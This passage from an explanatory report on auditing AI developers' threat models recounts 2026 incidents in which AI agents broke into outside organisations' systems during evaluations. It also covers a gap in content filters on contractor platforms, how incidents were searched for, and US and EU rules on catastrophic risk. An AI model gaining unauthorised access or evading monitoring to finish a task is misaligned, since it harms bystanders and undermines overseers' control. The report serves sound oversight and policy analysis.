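Finally, the auditor checks her table against real incidents. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, got into systems outside the tests they were taking. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it later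 found a fourth. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents should not have had it.

The documents Anthropic published before these disclosures did not clearly name this pathway. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) treated the danger from autonomous models mainly as sabotage. Its April report on Claude Mythos Preview had sections on models that copy themselves out of the company and models that run unnoticed inside it, followed by one called "Other pathways". Its policy in force from 8 July described misaligned AI as AI that could commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe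 much more likely. None of the eight pathways describes a model that breaks into a bystander's computer because it is trying to finish an exercise.

OpenAI's framework had tracked cybersecurity, the relevant skill, since 2023. Because a skill is only part of a pathway, an auditor would still want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had planned for an unreleased model using this skill, without being asked, against a company with no part in the test.

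None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so Anthropic has a fair reason not to list them as catastrophic pathways in its reports. They still bear on the catastrophic pathways, because Anthropic's arguments depend on noticing when a model misbehaves. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had happened in April. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. The fourth incident dated from January, so Anthropic already had an example of the missing pathway in its records when it published its February report.

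How Anthropic found the fourth incident also gives a rough test of its searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident turned up among them in August, while staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

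The wider search therefore caught all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This is encouraging, but with so few incidents, a search that catches only 47 per cent of them would still catch all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴). The people who designed the search also knew what they were looking for. All four incidents came from evaluations that the same outside partner had built, so the search might be more likely to miss one that looked different.

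After an incident, an auditor can establish that a pathway exists and that a list did not name it. It is harder to judge whether people should have foreseen it, because warnings from different documents look like a prediction once the reader knows what to pick out. The auditor can reduce this effect by relying only on what people wrote before the event. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and says it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. Barnett and Thiergart had also written in 2024 about harm by AI systems acting on their own. Neither warning predicted a break-in at a particular company during a test, but together they gave evaluators a reason to ask what a model might do to outsiders.

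An auditor can also easily give a threat model too much credit in hindsight. A heading such as "Other pathways" covers every possible incident, so it shouldn't count as having named one. It is fairer to give credit only if the wording would have led someone to carry out a particular check beforehand. Incidents are also a poor guide to how common a pathway is, because outsiders hear only about those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

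The August report also describes a gap that Anthropic found in its own access controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic first introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on the platforms the contractors used until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, which Anthropic's reviewers did not see. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many had not gone through screening that could stop someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

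In February Anthropic had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, so an auditor would have marked them "not mentioned". The omission looks like an oversight, since Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily and changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". An auditor could still have found it through a structured search, because asking who besides the public could use the models, and with which safeguards, would soon have led to the contractors.

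Anthropic later used a model to search everything people had written on these platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, another 378 came from red-team tests of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378 from red-team tests. They found a few conversations that could have served harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in up to a tenth of the 378. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in the real world, but it also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

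How many omissions an auditor can find depends on what the developer lets her see. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the August report itself, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review the section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes to conclude, among other things, that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The model acknowledged its conflict of interest in judging Claude models, but it could compare the report with the records behind it.

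An outside auditor who has only the report can't notice that it omits a platform she has never heard of. She should therefore ask the developer to list every group of people and every program that can access the model, along with the safeguards that apply to each. She should then add any missing groups or programs to her table.

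## How can an auditor judge whether an omission matters and whether it was biased?

An omission matters if including what was left out could change the decision that the evaluation informs. It is biased if people made it because of its effect on the result. An auditor should judge these separately, because people can miss a serious danger by honest mistake or dishonestly exclude one that turns out to be minor.

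Suppose a developer runs an AI model on its own computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer estimates a 0.4 per cent chance per year that someone will use the model to cause serious harm. Its policy sets a limit of 1 per cent, so it announces that the risk is within its tolerance. The auditor has compared the developer's list of pathways with her own in a coverage table, and found three that the estimate leaves out. (All the numbers are invented.)

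| Omitted pathway | Auditor's range for the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| People get dangerous help in languages in which nobody tested the filters | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| An intruder takes over the account of a business customer whose filters are off | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Someone steals the model's weights | 0.01% to 0.05% |

### How large would the omission have to be?

The developer has a margin of 0.6 percentage points (1.0 − 0.4), so an omitted risk reverses its conclusion if it adds more than that. This is a break-even analysis, which works out how large an unknown quantity would have to be to change a decision. An auditor can often tell that a risk is well below the break-even point even when she can't estimate it closely. Here the languages and the theft add far less than 0.6 points even at the top of their ranges. Only the hijacked accounts could reverse the conclusion on their own.

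Adding all three to the developer's figure gives

lowest total: 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.76%

highest total: 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.05 = 2.15%.

The omissions therefore add between 0.36 and 1.75 percentage points. The developer's limit of 1 per cent lies inside the range for the total, so the evidence doesn't show whether the model meets it. Without the hijacked accounts, the total would be between 0.46 and 0.65 per cent, and the model would meet the limit. The auditor should therefore spend nearly all her remaining time on those accounts.

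The two smaller pathways add between 0.06 and 0.25 points, so the hijacked accounts need to add only 0.35 to 0.54 points for the total to pass 1 per cent. An auditor who compared each omission separately with the full 0.6-point margin would miss this. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has a similar problem. In its outline, the developer claims that the assistant can pose the relevant risks only through the chosen pathway, but in the full version the developer claims only that no other pathway could take the risk above the threshold. On one reading, four other pathways that each added 0.2 points would be consistent with the second claim, yet together they would raise the total here from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent.

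The ends of the combined range are unlikely, since all three risks would have to be low, or all three high. If the auditor can say how confident she is in her ranges, she can also estimate the chance that the total exceeds the developer's limit. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the risk from hijacked accounts lies between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent, and her uncertainty is lognormal, like the errors of the five teams in the earlier example. Her middle estimate is then √(0.3 × 1.5), or 0.67 per cent, and the chance that this risk exceeds 0.6 per cent is about 59 per cent. With the other two risks at their middle estimates, the chance that the total exceeds the 1 per cent limit is about 76 per cent. These figures depend on the lognormal shape she assumed, so she should report only that the developer has probably exceeded its limit.

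### When nobody has a defensible number

The auditor estimated her range for hijacked accounts by breaking the risk into parts. The developer has switched off the filters for 40 business customers whose legitimate work kept triggering them. She assumes that each account has a 5 per cent chance of being hijacked in a year, so she expects two takeovers a year. She also assumes that between 0.15 and 0.75 per cent of takeovers lead to serious harm, though that range is little better than a guess.

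She can replace the guess with the break-even point. With two takeovers a year, the pathway adds 0.6 points if 0.3 per cent of takeovers, or one in 333, lead to serious harm. She can then ask security experts whether they are confident that the true figure is lower, which many people can answer even if they could not defend an estimate.

If they can't, she can ask them to rank the pathways. The break-even point is 1.5 times the risk the developer measured (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If the experts agree that intruders who face no filters are at least twice as dangerous as all the users who do, the developer's conclusion fails, even though nobody has estimated the intruders' risk as a percentage. But ranks can't be added, so two "mediums" and a "low" have no total, and multiplying a likelihood score of 3 by a severity score of 4 gives a 12 that doesn't measure anything.

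Structured expert judgement takes longer. Each expert works alone and gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. The experts then read one another's anonymised answers and revise their own in private, so that the most senior person doesn't decide the result. The auditor also asks them some questions whose answers she knows, to find out whose ranges usually contain the true value. She should publish the whole spread of estimates, because an average of 0.5 per cent could come from eight experts who agree, or from four who think the risk is 0.1 per cent and four who think it is 0.9 per cent.

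If the auditor settles every disagreement between experts by taking the most pessimistic answer, she can overestimate the total. In this audit, that method gives 2.15 per cent, but the true total could be as low as 0.76 per cent. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions, but warn that too many of them amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If the experts' answers still fall on both sides of the break-even point, the developer has to make a weaker claim.

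### A review that disputed the threat model

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main reason was that the model couldn't fully do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's models had already passed most of the automated tests of this ability, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees.

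METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disputes the scope of this argument in two places. METR argues that research could speed up dangerously without full automation, for example if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. Ruling out full automation leaves that possibility open. METR also objects that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field, such as biology or hacking, without arguing that the danger would appear in AI research first. METR thinks it probably would, but wants evidence.

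The survey couldn't fill these gaps, and it gave weak evidence even on the question it covered. Staff had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would all have ticked it. METR suggested adding an option below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such things well, because it had found in earlier trials that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

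Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one that includes this criticism and one that allows for the correction it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first version.

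METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical because it had no numerical break-even point. A critical problem was one severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. It graded both gaps in scope as significant and found no critical problems. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions.

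The possibility of acceleration without full automation soon became more pressing. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than working on its own. That is close to the pathway METR had found missing in the spring, but the new estimate concerns later models and doesn't show that the February conclusion was wrong.

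Anthropic's own threshold is roughly two years of progress in one year, and the company said in August that it did not believe it had reached that rate. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. As with the invented model, the range includes the threshold, which is a speed-up of about 2 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

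Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

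### Was the exclusion biased?

In the invented audit, the auditor now knows that the hijacked accounts matter, but not why the developer left them out. She first puts every draft of the threat model in date order. The March draft includes the accounts. On 2 June, the developer's security team ran a trial in which people posing as intruders got dangerous help on nearly every attempt. The 9 June draft omits the accounts, and the developer launched the AI model on 23 June.

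An auditor needs all the drafts because comparing only the first and the last can put a change at the wrong date. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared Anthropic's 2023 policy with the one in force when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The 2023 policy promised that Anthropic would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third, and the article reported that Anthropic had reached the third without doing so. A spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. If so, Anthropic dropped the promise about seven months before the launch, and the launch date is poor evidence of why. The article still had a point, because the main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

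The auditor then finds out who proposed removing the accounts and what that person knew. If an engineer who had never heard of the trial removed them because she thought another team was handling them, the timing is a coincidence. It may not be a coincidence if the head of product removed them a day after reading the trial's results.

A pattern across several exclusions can also help an auditor judge bias. Suppose the developer made seven changes to its threat model and all seven lowered the estimated risk. If honest changes were equally likely to raise or lower it, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time (0.5^7). But people often start with a long list of threats and cut it down, so honest changes may not be evenly split. If 80 per cent of honest changes lower the estimate, all seven would do so 21 per cent of the time (0.8^7), which is hardly suspicious. The auditor should therefore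 compare the pattern with how the developer normally edits its drafts.

An auditor should also look for one-sided checking, because correcting errors in only one direction biases a result even if everyone involved is honest. For example, Anthropic contacted only the employees whose survey answers suggested a higher risk. Others may have misread the question in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees it contacted, though METR had only summaries of the conversations.

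Finally, the auditor searches the developer's internal messages and earlier public statements for concern about the same risk. If the company warned its customers about hijacked accounts last year, it can't now claim it never thought of the danger. Such evidence shows that people knew about the risk, but it doesn't show why they left it out. They may have changed their minds for a good reason, and if so, somebody probably wrote it down at the time.

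The auditor can combine the clues using likelihood ratios. A clue's likelihood ratio is the chance of finding it if the exclusion was biased, divided by the chance of finding it if the exclusion wasn't. She multiplies the odds of bias by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose she starts by thinking that one in five such exclusions is biased, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that the change came within two weeks of the launch, and later finds a message in which the head of product proposes the change and gives the trial as the only reason.

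| Clue | Chance if biased | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Change within two weeks of launch | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Message from the head of product | 40% | 5% | 8 | 75% |

The timing barely changes her estimate because this developer reviews its threat model before every launch, so most of its honest changes also happen then. Timing would be much stronger evidence against a developer that launched a model every 26 weeks and made honest changes to its threat model at random times. Only one in 13 of those changes would fall in the two weeks before a launch, so the likelihood ratio would be about 12, and timing alone would raise the chance of bias from 20 to 75 per cent. The auditor therefore needs the history of earlier revisions to judge whether a change's date is evidence of bias.

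A good search that finds nothing is evidence against bias. If the auditor had read all the messages and found none like the one above, the likelihood ratio would have been 60 ÷ 95, or 0.63, and the chance of bias would have dropped from 27 to 19 per cent. If the developer had shown her only the messages it selected, finding nothing would have been very weak evidence.

All these inputs are judgements, and she can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent of each other both when she assumes the exclusion was biased and when she assumes it wasn't. The message and the minutes of the meeting where the head of product repeated it should count as one clue. Even if the chance of bias is 75 per cent, there is a one in four chance that she would be accusing an honest person. She would do better to publish the dates and the message, with the developer's explanation, than to announce a verdict.

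### Choosing a remedy

The safety claim needs correcting whether or not anyone was biased. If the auditor finds signs of bias, someone independent should also recheck the other exclusions the same people made, including those that looked too small to matter.

The obvious remedy is to test the omitted pathway, but some parts are much easier to test than others. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 1,000 simulated takeovers without serious harm to show that fewer than 0.3 per cent of takeovers lead to it, and a simulation can't show what a real intruder would do. The developer can more easily check the assumption that intruders take over 5 per cent of the accounts each year by looking through its records of past break-ins.

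The developer can also give the pathway an owner with the authority and money to reduce the risk. Telling customers to look after their passwords doesn't count unless there is evidence that they do, as one of the five tests of a justified exclusion requires. Suppose the head of security takes charge, finds that 32 of the 40 customers no longer need their filters off, and switches those filters back on. The expected number of takeovers of unfiltered accounts falls from 2 to 0.4 a year, and the risk from them falls to between 0.06 and 0.3 per cent. If the 32 filtered accounts now add negligible risk, the total risk is between 0.52 and 0.95 per cent, and the developer can truthfully claim to be within its limit.

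But the margin is very small. If one in 24 of the intruders who now run into filters went on to hijack one of the other eight accounts, the top of the range would reach 1 per cent.

If nobody can fix the problem in time, the developer should reword the claim:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "The yearly risk that someone will use our model to cause serious harm is 0.4 per cent, within our limit of 1 per cent." | "The yearly risk of serious harm through the pathways we tested is about 0.4 per cent. This does not include requests in languages we did not test, intruders who use the 40 business accounts without filters, or theft of the model. We estimate that these add between 0.36 and 1.75 percentage points, so we do not know whether the total is within our limit of 1 per cent." |

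The new claim is less convenient for the developer, but a customer or regulator can act on it. For example, a regulator might allow the launch on condition that the developer switches the filters back on.

Sometimes a decision depends on the total risk and cannot wait for a condition of that kind. If the developer were about to publish the weights, it should withhold its conclusion until it knows more, because it could never recall them. A hosted model is a less extreme case because the developer can still withdraw it.

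Raising the limit to 2.5 per cent would also remove the problem. But Gekker and colleagues want people to agree on thresholds when they design an evaluation, so that they don't argue about them once results are coming in. If the developer has a good reason to accept more risk, it can argue for a higher limit before its next evaluation.

### How audits go wrong

An auditor who accepts the client's scope may repeat its mistake. If this auditor had checked only the pathways on the developer's list, she could have confirmed the 0.4 per cent figure. Dividing the work among reviewers can have a similar effect. In its spring review, METR reviewed the section on automated research and stated that it had not reviewed those on chemical and biological weapons. This is a sensible way to divide a long document, but every reviewer can miss a risk that belongs to no section. The misalignment section of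 Anthropic's August report has a heading for considerations outside that section's scope. An auditor could start there and check whether another section covers each one.

An auditor's dependence on the client can also narrow an audit. Readers know only from Jurkovic and colleagues' disclosure that Anthropic had the right to veto their review of the misalignment section or redact any part of it, that Anthropic asked for no redactions, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

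An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and keep adding remote scenarios. If she lists 200 of them and allows each a risk of up to 0.01 per cent, together they raise the top of the risk range by 2 percentage points. The developer would then exceed its own limit even if none of the scenarios was realistic. Before adding a pathway, she should be able to describe each step and give some reason to think it could happen. She can stop looking when the pathways she is still finding add too little risk, even combined, to push the developer over its limit.

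Harm after the launch is almost no evidence that the developer left out the unfiltered accounts on purpose, though people will often treat it as proof. Suppose that a year after the launch, an intruder uses one of the accounts to cause serious harm. The accounts were just as dangerous if somebody forgot them as if somebody removed them to get a better result, so the likelihood ratio of the harm is close to 1. It is also close to 1 for a year in which nothing happens. Even if the true risk were 2.15 per cent, the highest in the auditor's range, about 98 years in 100 would pass without serious harm.

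## Which rules make it harder to narrow a threat model unnoticed?

An auditor can tell when a threat was removed from a developer's list only if someone kept the drafts and lets her read them. Rules can make her less dependent on goodwill by setting a minimum list of threats, requiring reasons for leaving others out, requiring publication, or having someone independent choose the threats. Existing rules mostly set a minimum or require publication, and they leave much of the choice to the developer.

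| Instrument | Legally binding? | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 | Legislature defines catastrophe, developer sets thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California |
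| EU code of practice | No, but it supports a binding law | In use since 2025 | Code names four risks, developer looks for others |
| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Developer |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | No | Took effect on 8 July 2026 | Developer |

### One definition in three states

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's law followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

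According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
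- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Because a harm has to meet several conditions at once, some very serious ones fall outside:

| Imaginary harm | Catastrophic under the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that injures 60 people | Yes | Meets every condition |
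| The same attack injures 45 people | No | Too few victims |
| A model acting alone steals $1.2 billion from a bank in one raid | Yes | Meets every condition |
| Hackers direct a model step by step to shut down hospitals, and 60 patients die | Probably not | Humans supervised the model |
| Fraudsters use a chatbot to cheat 100,000 people of $20,000 each | No | Humans were in charge, and there was no single incident |
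| Chatbots sway a national election | No | No deaths, injuries or property damage |

The hospital case is the most surprising, because hackers who use AI as a tool are among the attackers people worry about most. Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" supervision. A hacker who approves each step an AI agent takes is surely supervising it, though one who starts the agent and leaves it running overnight may not be.

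The definition handles the baseline better. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form without using a foundation model, the broad kind of AI model behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a rival's chatbot, or its own previous model, already gives it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three state laws use the same template. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier version of the New York bill covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would have excluded nearly every catastrophe, since even an alarming risk, such as a 2 per cent chance of disaster, does not make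 the disaster probable. The legislature has since replaced that wording, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

A shared definition is convenient for developers, but no state then covers the risks that the others leave out. Developers may then test only for what is on the statutory list. A developer that tests for everything in the definition can truthfully say it has assessed catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and many people will assume this includes election interference.

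California has no scheduled process for correcting this. Each year, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In Illinois, an agency will report annually from 2029 and may recommend any change to the law.

A minimum list is still useful when a company drops a category from its own policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why. They suggest that the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. California's definition includes both kinds of weapon, so Anthropic still has to address them there.

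### Reasons for changes and misleading claims

California requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would expose a developer that tried to delete a threat unnoticed. But nobody has to approve the justification, and Anthropic was already publishing reasons for its disputed threshold changes.

Whether a developer must explain a change may also depend on which document it changes. Anthropic states that its scaling policy does not adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk, and that it meets laws such as California's through separate documents. If only those documents count as its legal framework, the company could narrow the better-known policy without any legal duty to explain. A regulator could respond that the scaling policy is also a framework, because the law defines one as "documented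 technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk.

A ban on any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" comes closest to prohibiting gerrymandering. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The ban could therefore apply to the developer in the earlier audit if the developer knew about the hijacked accounts and still announced that its total risk was within the limit. A developer with no reason to think of those accounts would probably be exempt.

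The ban doesn't cover claims about harms outside the definition, such as political persuasion. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

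Two smaller duties could help an auditor spot a narrowed threat model. Developers must list the languages that each new model supports, and the auditor can compare that list with the languages in the safety tests. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so a threat model can't cover only the risks that arise after release. However, those summaries are confidential, and only officials can check them for omissions.

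The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents probably didn't qualify, since nobody is known to have died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. They might have qualified if an agent had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only in certain circumstances. This part of the law alone probably didn't require the developers to report the break-ins.

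### What the Illinois auditors will check

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* explains that this date would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

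The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties under the main section of the Act. The law firm Akerman takes this to mean checking whether developers follow their own stated protocols. Such an audit would catch a developer that promised to test for insider theft and didn't, but it could miss one that never made the promise. For example, if a framework requires filters on public products but doesn't mention the platforms that contractors use, the auditor could find every required filter in place and report full compliance.

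The auditor may be able to go further, because the section she has to check includes the ban on misleading statements. She could reasonably ask whether the developer's public claims go beyond what it tested. The Act also entitles her to unredacted versions of the published documents and to other materials reasonably necessary for her work, so she might learn about the contractors. But a cautious auditor could treat her task as a checklist, and it won't be clear which approach prevails until the first reports appear.

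Illinois bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and from being paid according to what she finds. But the developer still chooses and pays her, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors, and Illinois has not adopted the reforms that made those auditors more honest. It does require the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, which at least lets outsiders see how broad the audit was.

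### The European code

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

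The code would catch some narrowing that the American laws miss. OpenAI signed it in 2025, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for models it offers in the EU even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. The code's cyberattack category covers attacks that people direct, such as hackers using a model against hospitals, as well as those a model carries out without supervision.

The code's main protection against developers treating its list of risks as complete is the duty to look for others. This could bring in a threat that nobody had thought of when the code was written. But developers do the search themselves, and one that holds a single meeting and finds nothing could claim to have done its duty. Developers also decide how much of each risk is acceptable and give their reasons.

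Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. The office is therefore in the best position to notice when a developer hasn't looked thoroughly for risks, because it can compare several developers' reports and ask why one left out a risk that the others took seriously.

### Promises without a law behind them

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes terms that include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could reveal that a company had broken its own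 rules. But the reported terms cover who checks a company, not which threats it must consider, so a company could keep every promise while using a very narrow threat model.

Anthropic's policy is more specific. It requires each risk report to state the criteria the company uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. A reader can then argue that a missing threat meets the criteria and should have been included. The rule would be more useful if Anthropic also had to list the threats it considered and rejected, because criteria alone don't show whether anyone thought of a particular threat.

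The policy's rules on the baseline are unusually strong. Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models make its own marginal contribution small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's oversight trust must both approve the report. A developer that followed these rules could not make a large risk look small by choosing a convenient comparison.

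Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. Readers can then see what was deleted, but they still have to judge whether a change labeled a "clarification" is only a clarification.

Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is redacted so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. A report with no redactions could therefore leave out an entire pathway without triggering a review. Anthropic also sets the research threshold, so making it harder to cross would delay compulsory review. The oversight trust can request a review at any time, and Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR to review reports.

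Williams and Freund came to see the new reports as valuable, but they object that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". The policy provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic had failed to log a change, but would have no reason to notice that it had overlooked a threat.

Employees may be better placed to notice a gap in the threat model. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and someone who works with contractors might see that it doesn't mention contractors. Until July 2026, the promise of a complete report covered all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but an incomplete threat model might not count as a breach.

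### Should developers publish their threat models?

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge makers of software and digital devices to publish the threats they considered and what they did about them. Customers could then compare the list with their own worries. A hospital choosing an infusion pump, for example, could see before buying whether the pump sends its logs to the manufacturer. The list should include threats the maker believes it has dealt with, since readers will otherwise wonder whether anyone considered them. If obvious threats are missing from the list, customers can treat this as a warning.

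In a position paper, two specialists who have written books on threat modelling recall the COVID-19 exposure notification system that Apple and Google built. Many critics had objected to designs they only imagined, and a public document on risks and mitigations gave them the real one to argue about. This recollection isn't experimental evidence, and it doesn't show that published threat models are wider than private ones. A maker that knows customers will read its threat model might even leave out embarrassing threats, though it would then risk someone noticing.

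The usual objection to publishing a threat model is that it shows attackers where to strike. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that if describing a weakness is dangerous, the maker should fix it. They add that determined attackers find weaknesses anyway, and give the example of Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, where secrecy didn't keep out the computer worm Stuxnet. Where some secrecy is necessary, a maker can say that a defence exists without describing it, as banknote printers do with hidden security features.

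This reply is weaker for flaws that nobody can fix soon, such as an AI model's remaining vulnerability to jailbreaks. A detailed threat model for biological weapons could also teach people how to make them, which would be much more dangerous than listing the ways to open a door lock.

A developer could decide what to publish by asking how easily an attacker could find it out anyway. Anyone can discover in an afternoon that a chatbot's filters work badly in Swahili, so hiding that nobody tested Swahili mainly keeps customers from knowing. An attacker would have much more trouble discovering which 40 business accounts have no filters, so the developer should publish that such accounts exist but show the names only to an auditor.

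### Registering the threat model before testing

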